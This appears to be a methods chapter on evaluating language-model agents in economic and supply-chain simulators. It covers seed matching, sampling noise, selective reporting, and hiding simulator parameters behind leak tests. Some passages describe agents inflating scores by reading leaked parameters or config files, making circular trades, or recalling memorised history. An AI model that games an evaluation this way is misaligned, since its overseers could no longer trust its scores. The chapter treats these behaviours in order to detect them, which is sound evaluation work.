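The correlation also depends on how similar the two policies are. In the one-equation economy with a = 0.9, 100 periods and normally distributed shocks, the losses of the rules k = 1 and k = 1.8 have a correlation of about 0.85. Their true losses differ by 0.19. The difference measured in one run of each has a standard deviation of about 0.24 on separate seeds and 0.11 on a shared seed, so matching seeds makes the gap much easier to detect. The correlation between the losses under no action and under k = 1.8 is only about 0.32, and the losses under no action vary far more, so matching removes only about 4 percent of the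 variance of the measured difference. If the correlation is negative, for example because one firm profits from the shortages that ruin the other, matching increases that variance.

*Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how small the saving can be with language models. The agents played Werewolf, a party game in which players with secret roles try to identify the wolves among them. On 200 shared seeds, the villagers' side won 20.5 percent of games when the agents had no estimates of the other players' roles and 39 percent when a program supplied them. Adding the estimates changed 58 seeds from a loss to a win and 21 from a win to a loss. The other 121 seeds had the same winner both times, so they don't help to show which version is better. McNemar's test, which compares the two kinds of change, gives a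 p-value below 0.001.

These counts imply a correlation of only about 0.1 between the two versions, so sharing seeds reduced the variance of the difference by about a tenth. The result is convincing mainly because there were 200 seeds. Agents followed the top recommendation only about a fifth of the time, so Gao and colleagues don't claim to know why the estimates helped.

### When the same seed produces different shocks

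A typical simulator takes the next number in the seed's sequence whenever it needs one. If an action uses up a number, every later event receives a different one. Suppose two firms run on the same seed, but only firm B buys a market survey, whose result is random:

| Number in the sequence | Used in firm A's run for | Used in firm B's run for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | demand, week 1 | survey result |
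| 0.78 | supplier delay, week 1 | demand, week 1 |
| 0.12 | demand, week 2 | supplier delay, week 1 |
| 0.95 | supplier delay, week 2 | demand, week 2 |

The firms face different demand and delays from the first week on, even though both runs use the same seed. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) gives the example of a placebo vaccine in an epidemic simulator. The vaccine protects nobody, but the program draws a random number for each recipient to check whether it worked. Those extra draws change who infects whom for the rest of the run.

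Each run is still a valid random run, so the average difference between the policies remains unbiased. But the covariance between their results largely disappears, so sharing seeds does little to reduce the number of runs needed. Comparisons on individual seeds also lose their meaning. If a report says that the agent handled seed 17's recession better than the rule did, the two may have faced different recessions.

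The simplest remedy is to store the full list of shocks before any policy acts. In the one-equation economy, that list is ε(1), ε(2) and so on to the end of the run. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), a supply-chain simulation, fixes 26 weeks of shocks this way. The method works only if actions do not affect which shocks occur, though they can affect how much damage the shocks do.

In many simulators, actions change which random events occur. For example, a firm with more customers has more possible cancellations. The designer can give each component its own random stream, as Chen and colleagues do in CEO-Bench, so that buying market research doesn't alter demand. But within one component, an extra draw still shifts all the later ones.

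Buffalo and colleagues therefore calculate each random number from the seed and a name for the event, such as "customer 212, cancellation, day 40". The same event then receives the same number in every run, no matter what happened before it. Events that occur in only one run have no counterpart in the other. Klein and colleagues use a related method that gives each type of decision its own stream of random numbers and each simulated person a fixed position in each stream. In some of their disease models, this reduced the number of simulations needed for a given standard error more than tenfold.

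Simulators for language-model agents need carefully chosen event names, because an agent can phrase the same request in many ways. In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) studied an agent in a simulated office whose software tools fail at random. Each event's name consists of the tool, the record the agent is trying to use and the attempt number. It leaves out the wording of the request, so the agent cannot escape an outage by rephrasing.

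An evaluator can check that policies run on the same seed face the same shocks by having the simulator log each shock's event name and value. Any event that appears in two policies' logs should have the same value in both. This check works best with policies that don't use a language model, because they repeat exactly, so any discrepancy comes from the simulator. The evaluator can also add a placebo action that draws a random number but changes nothing else. If adding it changes the outcome, the matching is broken. An unchanged outcome is weaker evidence that the matching works, because other actions may still disturb the sequence of random numbers.

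Random seeds do not control other participants that run on language models, such as the trading partners in CoffeeBench, so an evaluator can give every policy the same festivals and bean harvests but not the same negotiations.

### The language model's own noise

Even a perfect event tape doesn't control the language model's own sampling. The model usually picks each word at random from a set of likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 it should always pick the most likely word, but small differences in how the servers round and group their calculations still change the output. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, a 2026 paper on agents in partly hidden environments, reports that its model provider's answers varied even with a fixed sampling seed.

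*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this noise in 60,000 runs of coding agents. Each agent attempted the same 500 programming tasks ten times. Its best and worst success rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the model and software, and setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation. Two runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text and went on to different solutions. Averaging over 500 tasks smooths out much of the noise in these success rates. A single 500-day business simulation has no such averaging, and an early difference in pricing can affect the rest of the run.

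The evaluator therefore has two sources of noise to measure. Suppose an agent's average lead over a fixed rule varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3, and repeated runs on one seed vary around that average with a standard deviation of 6. With n seeds and m runs of the agent on each, the variance of the mean lead is

Var(mean lead) = 9/n + 36/(n·m)

The table shows three ways to allocate 30 runs. The last column gives the standard error an evaluator would calculate from the spread of the results.

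| Design | True standard error | Standard error the evaluator sees |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seeds, 1 run each | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 10 seeds, 3 runs each | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 1 seed, 30 runs | 3.19 | 1.10 |

The single-seed design is the least accurate but looks the most precise, because its runs contain no information about other seeds. The second row applies only if the evaluator averages the three runs on each seed and then calculates the standard error from the ten averages. Treating the 30 runs as independent would make the interval too narrow.

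New seeds are a better use of runs than repeats for estimating the mean, but repeats are necessary to find out where the variation comes from. With one run per seed, an agent that always fails in a certain kind of recession looks the same as one that failed there once by chance, and a count of wins mixes the two. Sakib runs a policy eight times on each of eight event tapes and calculates the share of the variance in its score that the tapes explain, naming it the luck share, λ. Using the same tape for two runs of a policy multiplies the variance of the difference between their scores by 1 − λ. If λ is 0.2, as in the example above (9 out of 45), matching reduces that variance by only a fifth, and more runs are needed to average out the remaining noise. The luck share is a form of intraclass correlation, a statistic that *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes for reporting how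 stable an agent's results are.

### The Belief-State Engine protocol

Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, planned an evaluation that combines matched seeds with repeated runs. Their engine calculates the probability of each possible hidden state from the observations and gives the language model only those probabilities. They planned to compare it with six other methods on 300 seeds per environment. Each seed fixes the hidden starting state and the observation noise. Each language-model method would run three times per seed with different sampling seeds, for 900 episodes per environment.

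The plan uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test and bootstrap intervals. The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences between two policies' scores by size, ignoring their sign, and then compares the ranks of the positive differences with those of the negative ones. One extreme seed therefore cannot decide the result, which is useful in business simulators, where a few runs can earn many times more than the rest. For the bootstrap interval, Chattopadhayay and Halder draw a new set of results at random from the original ones, with repetition, and recalculate the mean. They do this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the means. For a matched comparison, the evaluator should draw whole seeds, so that the two scores on each seed stay together.

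The full plan needed about 100,000 calls to a paid model, which exceeded the researchers' budget, and they list what they left out. They used 40 seeds for the main comparison and 25 for tests with parts of the engine changed, with one sampling seed instead of three. They ran three of the ten planned variations and skipped a replication on an openly available model. They report running three of the six baselines, but that count includes their own engine, so they ran only two.

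One environment was the Tiger problem, in which the agent must choose between two doors. Opening the correct door earns 10 points, opening the other loses 100, and listening loses 1 but indicates the tiger's position with 85 percent accuracy. The agent with the engine chose correctly on 38 of 40 seeds, and each baseline did so on 32. The results tables give an interval for each method but none for the differences between methods, so the analysis doesn't take advantage of the shared seeds.

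The strength of the result depends on which seeds the engine failed on. If a baseline also failed on those two seeds, the engine won six seeds against that baseline and lost none, and a simple test on the wins gives a p-value of 0.03. If the baseline succeeded on both, the engine won eight and lost two, and the p-value is 0.11.

An accidental repetition shows how much the missing sampling seeds matter. Chattopadhayay and Halder reran the same version of the engine for the 25-seed tests, and its success rate was 84 percent instead of 95. In their second environment, a network-security task, its mean return was 6.10 in one set of runs and −2.80 in the other. The gap of 8.9 is more than three times the engine's lead over the simplest baseline. Chattopadhayay and Halder attribute the gap to variation in the language model's output, but different seeds may explain part of it, since the two sets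 of runs shared only some seeds.

### Selecting runs, seeds and prompts

Matching seeds does not help if the evaluator reports only the best results. If an agent's scores follow a normal distribution, the best of three runs lies on average 3/(2√π) ≈ 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten about 1.5. This bias favours agents with more variable scores. If two agents have the same mean score but standard deviations of 2 and 10, their best runs out of three will average about 1.7 and 8.5 points above that mean. A model's rank by best run in CEO-Bench therefore reflects its variability as well as its typical result.

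Bjarnason and colleagues report that one coding agent solved 34.4 percent of tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9 percent at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5 percent in all five. A company that can try five times and check the answers may care about the 52.9 percent figure, but a central bank sets one interest rate at a time and cannot keep the best of five outcomes.

Selecting seeds changes what the average measures. Deb and Krishnan chose 50 seeds from a pool of 200. They discarded seeds on which their two reference policies had almost equal costs and included many with several crises at once (23 of the 50). They chose the seeds before running any agents, so the selection didn't favour a particular model, and they report the groups separately. But the overall mean measures performance in unusually difficult half-years. To estimate performance in an ordinary half-year, one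 would need to include the easy seeds and weight each group by how often it occurs without selection.

Developers can also adjust a prompt until it works on public seeds. Advice to build up stock before week 9 may raise the score only because demand surges in week 10 on those seeds. Running a baseline on the same seeds wouldn't reveal this, since nobody tuned the baseline to them. Developers should finalize the prompt on one set of seeds, then run it once on another set they didn't use for tuning.

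The measure of success should also be chosen in advance. Sakib registered the success criteria before training agents with shared and with separate event tapes. When tools failed at random, the agents trained on shared tapes finished 5.1 percentage points ahead on average, and were ahead on all three training seeds. But they missed the main registered criterion, which concerned their progress during training. Without the registration, the paper could easily have presented the 5.1-point lead as its main result.

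### Failed calls and default actions

A call to a language model can time out or return a reply in a format the simulator cannot read. The surrounding software then often substitutes a default action, such as leaving the interest rate unchanged, and continues the run. The agent's score then includes this action as if the agent had chosen it.

Such failures can lower an agent's loss and look like good judgement when shocks to the economy fade quickly on their own. In the one-equation economy with a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, an agent that follows the rule k = 1 overreacts and has a loss of 1.10. If half of its replies fail at random and the default is no action, the loss falls to 1.07. With a = 0.9, the same failures raise the loss from 1.19 to 1.94. A comparison between two models can therefore depend on how reliable each model's connection was.

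Evaluators have to decide which failures to count against the model. Chattopadhayay and Halder count default actions and do not retry failed calls, because users would encounter the same failures in practice. This makes sense when the model produces unreadable replies. A server outage doesn't reflect the model's judgement, so rerunning the affected seed is fairer. Dropping failed runs is risky because an agent may fail most often on the difficult seeds. An evaluator who excludes a seed should exclude it for every policy.

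Gao and colleagues log each substitution. In the 200 games with role estimates, the software replaced 28 of 11,724 decisions, or 0.24 percent, which is too few to explain the change in win rate. They also point out that equal failure rates can do unequal harm. The villagers' witch may lose her turn when a call fails, whereas another wolf can make up for a wolf's failed call. They therefore analyze any version with an unusual error rate separately. Researchers who use economic simulators could do the same by publishing the number of default actions per run and the score with and without the affected seeds.

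### Advantages that remain on matched seeds

Using the same seeds for every policy removes luck in the shocks from the comparison, but the other explanations of a high score remain. An agent that copied its response from a configuration file would win on nearly every seed, and so would a firm that made circular trades if the score counted revenue. In both cases, running more seeds would only make the evaluator more certain of a lead that doesn't reflect competence.

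## Keeping the simulator's parameters hidden from the agent

To rule out a copied answer, the evaluator has to hide the simulator's parameters from the agent and then check that none leaked. Knowing exactly what the agent could see also helps explain a low score, which can come from missing information as well as from poor judgement.

### What to separate

The evaluator has to keep four things apart:

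- The parameters and the true state. In the one-equation economy, these are a, b and the current value of x. Future shocks belong here too.
- The observations.
- The scoring code, which may use every hidden number but should run where the agent can neither read nor edit it.
- The agent's tools, the functions it uses to request data, make calculations and submit decisions.

The safest arrangement is to run the simulator and the scoring code on a separate machine that exchanges only messages with the agent. If the agent has a terminal on the simulator's machine, one command may be enough to print the parameters.

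*RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these parts explicitly. The agent runs a simulated supermarket with 96 products and five possible suppliers for each. Its read-only tools report cash, stock, sales, supplier prices, customer ratings, return rates and news. A second set of tools lets it save notes and run Python code in a sandbox, where the code can request data but can't change the store. Only a third set can change prices, order stock, rearrange the shelves or end the day. No tool returns a supplier's true quality or the size of a news event's effect on demand, so the agent has to judge quality from returns and ratings.

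### How information leaks and how to find out

Parameters can still reach the agent through channels that the designer overlooked. Each common channel has a test:

| Channel | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | The instructions mention a demand peak in December | Rerun without the suspicious sentences |
| Variable names | A data field has the name "true_demand" | Replace names with random codes and rerun |
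| Error messages | A rejected action returns the exact limit it broke | Submit many invalid actions by script and search the replies for hidden values |
| Readable files | A log or settings file sits in a folder the agent can open | Plant a marker value and record every file the agent opens |
| Documentation | A tool's description includes the demand formula | Compare runs with full and minimal descriptions |
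| Public source code | The agent finds the simulator's code online | Block internet access and change the published parameters |

Product names can reveal information that a simulator's instructions leave out. In the equipment-buying task in *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026), the agent buys equipment for workers without knowing how effective each product is. Products of the same kind can replace one another, but a plan that lacks any one kind supports no workers. The instructions don't list the kinds, but product codes such as A1, A4 and B2 make them easy to guess. In the task's sample notes, the agent sorts the products by letter before its first purchase. The hint may be intentional, since Fish and colleagues list only the effectiveness scores as unknown. If the codes were random, the agent would also have to discover the kinds.

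Error messages can leak a parameter without naming it. In the one-equation economy, responses above k = (1 + a)/b = 3.8 make deviations grow without limit. If the simulator rejects such a response and reports the maximum of 3.8, the agent learns that (1 + a)/b = 3.8. It can also observe that 40 percent of each deviation carries over under k = 1, so a − b = 0.4. The two equations give a = 0.9 and b = 0.5.

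A marker can be a meaningless string in a file the agent has no reason to open. If the string turns up in the agent's notes, the agent read the file. A false parameter value also shows whether the agent used what it read. Suppose the settings file gives b as 0.25 while the simulator runs on 0.5. An agent that trusts the file will choose k = 0.9/0.25 = 3.6, and its loss will be 5.26, the same as if it had done nothing. An agent that learns from the data will move towards 1.8. But moving towards 1.8 is weaker evidence that the agent didn't read the file, because it may have read the false value and rejected it after comparing it with the data.

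Another test uses only the agent's first decision. The evaluator starts two versions of the economy, one with b = 0.5 and one with b = 0.25, both with inflation 2 points above target. The agent receives the same prompt in both, so its first decisions should follow the same distribution. If it tends to choose −3.6 in one version and −7.2 in the other, b has leaked. Each trial needs only one decision, so the evaluator can run hundreds.

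If a channel is hard to inspect, the evaluator can compare runs with and without it on matched seeds. A lower score without the channel suggests a leak, provided the channel carried nothing the agent legitimately needed. It also helps to give the agent the parameters openly in a separate set of runs. If its score rises sharply, the agent probably didn't have them before. If the score stays the same, the agent may already have known them, or it may be unable to use them.

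These tests cover the simulator and its surroundings. They don't detect what the model learned in training, which requires tests of its own.

### Not knowing the state and not knowing the parameters

An agent can be ignorant of the economy's current state, its parameters, or both. The state changes every period, so the agent has to keep estimating it throughout the run. Parameters usually stay fixed, so an agent can learn them early and use them for the rest of the run.

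To see what ignorance of the state costs, suppose the policymaker in the one-equation economy knows a and b but sees only a noisy reading of inflation, y(t) = x(t) + η(t). The measurement error η(t) has mean zero and variance v². Under the rule u(t) = −k·y(t), the policy also reacts to the error:

x(t+1) = (a − bk)·x(t) − bk·η(t) + ε(t)

V = (s² + b²k²v²) / (1 − (a − bk)²)

With a = 0.9, b = 0.5 and both variances equal to 1, the losses are:

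| Policy | Loss |
|---|---|
| No action | 5.26 |
| k = 1.8 applied to the noisy reading | 1.81 |
| k = 1.08 applied to the noisy reading | 1.48 |
| k = 1.8 applied to true inflation | 1.00 |

The best response to a noisy reading is gentler than the best response to an exact one, because part of each apparent deviation is measurement error. If the shocks and errors are normally distributed, no policy based only on the readings can achieve a long-run loss below 1.48.

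The policy that reacts to true inflation is a privileged oracle. An agent that applies k = 1.8 to the noisy readings loses 0.81 more than this oracle. Of that gap, 0.48 comes from not seeing true inflation, and even a perfect agent limited to the readings would lose that much. The other 0.33 comes from reacting too strongly to the readings. A comparison with the privileged oracle combines these two amounts, so it doesn't show how much of the gap the agent could have avoided. The policy with k = 1.08 is a fair oracle because it sees only what the agent sees, and the agent's gap to it is the avoidable 0.33.

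An agent that doesn't know the parameters may also need to experiment. Suppose it sees true inflation but always responds with k = 1. Its data then follow x(t+1) = 0.4·x(t) + ε(t), from which it can learn that a − b = 0.4 but not the values of a and b. They could be 0.9 and 0.5, for which the best k is 1.8, or 0.6 and 0.2, for which it is 3. However long the agent waits, it can't tell these cases apart unless it varies its response. Experimenting lowers its score at first, so an agent that is learning well may score worse over a short run than one that sticks with a reasonable guess.

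### RetailBench's privileged oracle

Zhang and colleagues ran seven language models in their simulated supermarket for 180 days, starting with 30,000 in cash and paying 600 a day in rent. They report each model's best run, chosen first by how long the store survived. Only GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lasted all 180 days, ending with net worths of 24,351 and 10,121. A rule-based oracle reached 131,510.

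The oracle reads the suppliers' true quality scores and the effects of news events directly from the simulator. For each product, it buys from the supplier with the highest quality and sets the price that earned the most in past sales. Zhang and colleagues call it a privileged reference and say it isn't optimal, so an agent could exceed 131,510.

The gap of 107,159 between the oracle and GPT-5.5 therefore has several possible sources. The models chose the best supplier for only 21.5 percent of order lines, about the same as choosing at random among five, and the cheapest for 55.6 percent. They may have been unable to tell which supplier was best, or they may have known enough from ratings and returns but still preferred a low price. The oracle had the quality scores, and it had no limits on prompt length or memory. It also acted on 38 products a day, while no model in the selected runs averaged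 more than eight.

Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence that the models used information badly. GPT-5.5 consulted all the required types of information before 97 percent of its orders and price changes, yet its prices differed by 18 percent on average from the price with the best past profit, which the models could estimate from visible records. The oracle's prices differed from that benchmark by only 2 percent, but this doesn't show that the benchmark is right, because the oracle sets prices by nearly the same calculation.

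A second version of the oracle would help separate these causes. It would use the same rule but judge suppliers by their return rates and ignore the hidden effects of news. If it earned, say, 100,000, the rule's access to hidden information would account for 31,510 of the gap, and other causes would account for the remaining 75,649.

### STOCKTAKE and its fair oracle

Deb and Krishnan built STOCKTAKE around a fair oracle. The agent imports electronics for 26 weeks and tries to keep total costs low. Each week it decides how much to order, which supplier to use, and whether to ship through the Suez Canal or around Africa. Shipping through the canal normally costs $4 a unit and takes three weeks, while air freight costs $15 a unit and takes one week. Each unit of unmet demand costs $20, and each unit in stock or in transit costs $1 a week.

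Six hidden processes drive these costs:

| Process | Possible trouble | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | promotion, seasonal rise, lasting decline | noisy sales figures and forecasts |
| Supplier | the cheapest supplier stops shipping or closes | a scorecard that makes the supplier look better than it is |
| Freight | rates rise to four times normal | a noisy price index |
| Port | congestion or a customs hold | noisy waiting times |
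| Quality | 6 percent of units are defective | inspection results |
| Canal | closure | ship counts that fall equally for a closure and a false alarm |

The agent must write a short explanation with every order, so each run produces 26 statements of what the agent believed. The instructions give the costs and describe the six processes in words, but they omit most of the probabilities. One line suggests switching to the reliable supplier once the cheap one seems to be failing, although Deb and Krishnan say the instructions contain no strategy advice.

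The floor is a base-stock policy, a standard inventory rule. Every week it orders enough to bring stock and outstanding orders up to a fixed target:

target = μL + zσ√L = 20 × 4 + 1.67 × 4 × √4 ≈ 93 units

Here μ is average weekly demand, L is the number of weeks to cover, σ is the standard deviation of demand, and z sets the safety margin. The rule does not use any of the warning signs.

The fair oracle uses a Bayes filter, which keeps a probability for each possible condition of each process. Every week it projects those probabilities forward from the last observation, then updates them with the new one. For example, suppose the filter gives a probability of 1 that trouble is building at the canal, and that in the next week the chance of a closure is 0.50 and the chance of a false alarm is 0.20. Ship counts look the same in both cases, so if they collapse, the probability of a real closure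 is 0.50/(0.50 + 0.20) = 71 percent. The oracle then samples about 200 possible futures from its probabilities, tries a short list of actions on each, and takes the action with the lowest average cost. Its choices vary with the random sample, so Deb and Krishnan average 20 runs on each seed.

The skill score places the agent's total cost on a scale where the floor policy scores 0 and the oracle scores 1. On seed 1, the floor policy cost 9,101 dollars, the oracle 6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 8,539. The model's skill is therefore (9,101 − 8,539)/(9,101 − 6,932) = 0.26, meaning that it saved about a quarter as much as the oracle did with the same observations.

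Each of four models played all fifty seeds once. Another language model read their explanations and recorded which of the six processes they described as a current problem. A period of trouble counts as detected if the agent names the right process at any time after the trouble begins.

| Model | Trouble detected | Mean skill | Median skill | Seeds on which it beat the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
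| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 0.65 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 0.45 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | −0.08 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 0.15 | 28 of 50 |

The skill figures exclude one seed on which the floor policy was cheaper than the oracle. All four models detected most of the trouble, usually in the week it began, but two had a mean skill below the floor. One of these, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, beat the floor on more than half of the seeds, so its negative mean comes from large losses on the others.

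Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail mainly at acting on what they know. Two of their examples show opposite mistakes, ordering too little and ordering too much. On seed 1, Claude Sonnet 5 recognised that the port was becoming congested and skipped its sea order. Six weeks later it had no stock, but it declined to order more because 104 units were in transit, even though many were stuck behind the congestion. The oracle kept placing modest orders, which arrived once the port cleared. On seed 25, DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly identified a canal closure that lasted two weeks. It paid for air freight and ordered 80 more units when it already had 117 in transit and was selling about 20 a week. Its skill on that seed was −1.45.

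Deb and Krishnan also say that GPT-5.4 used protective measures too little, partly because it never ordered an inspection in 63 percent of the seeds with serious quality problems. By their own cost figures, skipping inspections may have been sensible. In a batch of 20 with 6 percent defective, an inspection costs 40 dollars and saves at most about 29 dollars on average. It recovers about 70 percent of defective units, or 0.84 units on average, and each one saves 15 dollars of rework and at most a 20-dollar lost sale.

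### The knowing-doing rate

Deb and Krishnan measure the gap between diagnosis and action with a knowing-doing rate. They take the weeks in which the agent correctly named a current problem and calculate the share in which it still ran out of stock. A high rate seems to mean the agent knew about the problem but failed to protect itself.

The rate doesn't rank the models well, however. It was highest for Claude Sonnet 5 (34 percent), which had the second-best skill, and lowest for Grok 4.5 (24 percent), which finished below the floor. An agent can avoid running out by buying far too much protection, and the rate doesn't count that expense.

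The severity of the trouble also affects it:

| Model | Ran out of stock, trouble named | Ran out of stock, trouble not named |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 26% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26% | 11% |
| Grok 4.5 | 24% | 12% |

Every model ran out of stock more often in weeks when it had correctly identified the problem, probably because severe problems are both easier to notice and harder to withstand. A shortage can also result from an order the agent placed weeks earlier, before any trouble was visible. The shortage rate in those weeks therefore shows that a correct diagnosis often fails to prevent a shortage, but not how many of those shortages a better decision would have prevented.

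### What the fair oracle still knows

STOCKTAKE's oracle has no more information about the simulator's state than the agent does. Its one advantage, which Deb and Krishnan disclose, is that its filter uses the true probabilities, while the agent has only a description of them in words.

Hiding the parameters affects the conclusion that the models failed to act on what they knew. A congested port has a 0.85 probability of staying congested each week, up to a limit of eight weeks, so an average episode lasts about five weeks. The oracle uses these numbers to decide whether to keep ordering. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly identified the congestion but had to guess how long it would last, and 26 weeks contain too few episodes to learn this well. Its mistake may therefore have been partly a wrong forecast. A separate set of runs in which the agent gets the full table of probabilities would show how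 much of the gap comes from not knowing them.

The detection figures also don't penalise false alarms, so an agent that complained about all six processes every week would detect every problem immediately. A stricter measure is the share of troubled weeks in which the model named at least one real problem. That share ranges from 69 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 80 percent for Grok 4.5. This measure doesn't penalise false alarms either, but it shows that the models overlooked more than the detection figures of 84 to 88 percent suggest.

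In other respects, the oracle is at a disadvantage. It considers only three order sizes. The agent can pay 25 or 30 dollars for a report that reveals the true condition of the canal or the cheapest supplier, but the oracle never buys one. A skill of 1 is not the maximum, since the models scored above it in 33 of 196 runs.

Each model played each seed only once, so the results don't show how much a model's score varies between runs on the same seed. That variation is probably too small to explain the 0.85 difference between the best and worst mean skill, but it could more easily explain the 0.13 difference between GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. A score on a single seed, such as the 0.26 above, could change considerably in a second run.

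### EconEvals and learning by exploration

Fish and colleagues directly tested whether agents can learn an unfamiliar environment. In each of three tasks, the agent made 100 attempts and received feedback after each one. It could look up its earlier results and keep notes. The researchers generated 12 versions of each task at each of three difficulty levels and gave the same versions to eight models released between May 2024 and November 2025.

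In the procurement task, the agent buys equipment. It knows its budget and the offers but has to learn how effective the products are from the number of workers each plan supports. Its score is its best plan as a percentage of the optimum. In scheduling, it assigns workers to jobs without knowing the preferences on either side. After each attempt, it learns of one or more pairs of a worker and a job that prefer each other to their current matches. The score compares the number of such pairs in its final assignment with the number in a random assignment, which scores 0. In pricing, it sets prices for up to ten products while customers' price sensitivity drifts or moves in cycles. The score is its profit over the last 50 attempts as a percentage of the maximum.

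At the hardest level, the average scores were:

| Model | Procurement | Scheduling | Pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6 | 86.1 | 71.9 |
| GPT-5 | 75.6 | 90.5 | 58.9 |
| o4-mini | 60.9 | 19.8 | 49.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.6 | 36.3 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.0 | 45.7 | 62.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35.5 | 16.1 | 39.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 33.6 | 10.9 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 9.0 | 3.2 | 46.7 |

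Fish and colleagues calculate the optimum in procurement and pricing from the hidden parameters, so the benchmark uses information the agent doesn't have. The design reduces this problem by letting the agent explore without penalty, which a central bank or a company can't do. A bad early plan doesn't lower the procurement score, and the first 50 attempts in pricing don't count.

The records of individual attempts give better evidence of learning than the scores alone. In scheduling, Fish and colleagues counted how often a model proposed an assignment with a conflict that earlier feedback had revealed. At the hardest level, models that did this less often scored higher, and its frequency explained 86 percent of the variation in scores among the eight models. In the easiest pricing task, Gemini 3 Pro Preview anticipated the changes in the best price in 10 of 12 versions, while GPT-5 adjusted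 much less well. An agent could hardly have anticipated those changes without learning the pattern from its sales data.

### Success without learning the parameters

If the leak tests find nothing, the agent probably didn't get its high score by reading the hidden parameters. But it may not have learned them either, because a single rule can score well for every value the designer might have chosen.

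Fish and colleagues ran such a rule in the scheduling task. Whenever feedback reveals a worker and a job that prefer each other, the rule matches them, without building a model of anyone's preferences. It scored 100 at the easiest level, 98.1 at the middle one and 76.0 at the hardest, and only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview did better overall. For the other six models, a good scheduling score is therefore not evidence of any ability beyond what this rule can do.

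*PrefBench* (Lei, 2026) found a larger gap between models and a simple rule. A seller negotiates the price of a set of car options with a simulated buyer for up to five rounds. The seller sees the buyer's age group, income group and replies, but not what the buyer is willing to pay. Across 7,500 negotiations, the best language model earned an average of $6,749, random offers earned $6,572, and the simple rule, which made gradual concessions, earned $14,774. The rule had no access to the hidden buyer variables either, so missing information can't explain why the models earned about $8,000 less. The models reached a deal in more than 99 percent of their negotiations, which suggests they were asking too little.

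The range of possible parameters determines whether a fixed rule is good enough. Suppose that in the one-equation economy a is always 0.9 and b is drawn from 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The rule k = 1.8 then has a loss of at most 1.03, and the lowest possible loss is 1.00, so learning b barely helps. If b can instead be 0.1 or 1, the fixed rule with the lowest worst-case loss is k = 1.64, which has a loss of 2.18 for both values. An agent that learns b can bring its loss close to 1.00. The evaluator should therefore find the best fixed rule over the whole range of parameters and use it as a baseline. An agent's score is evidence that it learned something about the parameters only if it beats this baseline on new draws.

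## Testing for remembered history and textbook models

An agent that can't read a simulator's parameters may still know good answers from its training. If the simulator replays real history, the agent may recall the actual data, such as monthly US unemployment. If the simulator runs a published economic model, the agent may recall the model's equations or the policy that textbooks recommend for it. Hiding the simulator's files doesn't remove either kind of memory, so the evaluator has to test for both.

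### What memory does to a score

Suppose the shocks in the one-equation economy come from a historical record, and the agent recalls each shock ε(t) with an error e(t) of variance m². It can then cancel the shock before it arrives:

u(t) = −(a·x(t) + ε(t) + e(t)) / b

x(t+1) = −e(t), and so V = m²

Perfect recall of the shocks gives a loss of 0, and recall with a standard error of 0.5 gives 0.25. The best policy without foresight has a loss of 1. A long-run loss well below 1 therefore suggests that the agent knew the shocks in advance, through memory or a leak. A loss above 1 doesn't rule out memory, because an agent can recall the shocks and still respond to them badly.

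The best-known standard policy is the Taylor rule, which the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993:

i = 2 + π + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5y

Here i is the central bank's interest rate, π is inflation, and y is the percentage by which output exceeds its sustainable level. The first 2 is the assumed interest rate after subtracting inflation, and the second 2 is the inflation target. With inflation at 4 percent and y at 0, the rule sets the interest rate at 7 percent. Taylor's rule raises the rate by 1.5 percentage points for each extra percentage point of inflation, three times as much as the variant in EconAgent.

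An agent could use a borrowed value of 1.5 as its response k in the one-equation economy. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, its loss would be 1.02 and its skill 0.99, even though it had learned nothing about a or b.

### What GPT-4o recalled

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) directly measured how well GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose training data end in October 2023, recalls economic history. They gave it the name of a data series and a date and asked for the value. The table shows the average size of its errors.

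| Series | January 1990 to September 2023 | From October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Inflation | 0.04 points | 0.38 points |
| 10-year Treasury yield | 0.06 points | 0.48 points |
| GDP growth | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
| S&P 500 share index, daily close | 0.61% | 16.87% |

The later samples are small, with 17 months for most of the economic series and six quarters for GDP growth. The later error for unemployment is also fairly low, because unemployment changes slowly, so an old figure is a reasonable guess. But guessing from old figures can't explain an error of 0.03 points over 405 months.

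The model also dated front pages of *The Wall Street Journal* from their headlines. It named the exact day for 47 percent of pages from the training period and for 8 percent of later ones. It recalled some series much better for recent years. For monthly changes in US employment, its average error was 66 percent over the whole training period but rounded to zero over the last nine years of that period. *Total Recall?* (2025), a Federal Reserve Board study, also found that recall weakens further back in time. The models it tested mixed first-published figures with later revisions and often treated data as available before their release date. An agent built on such a model may respond to a revised figure that no policymaker had at the time.

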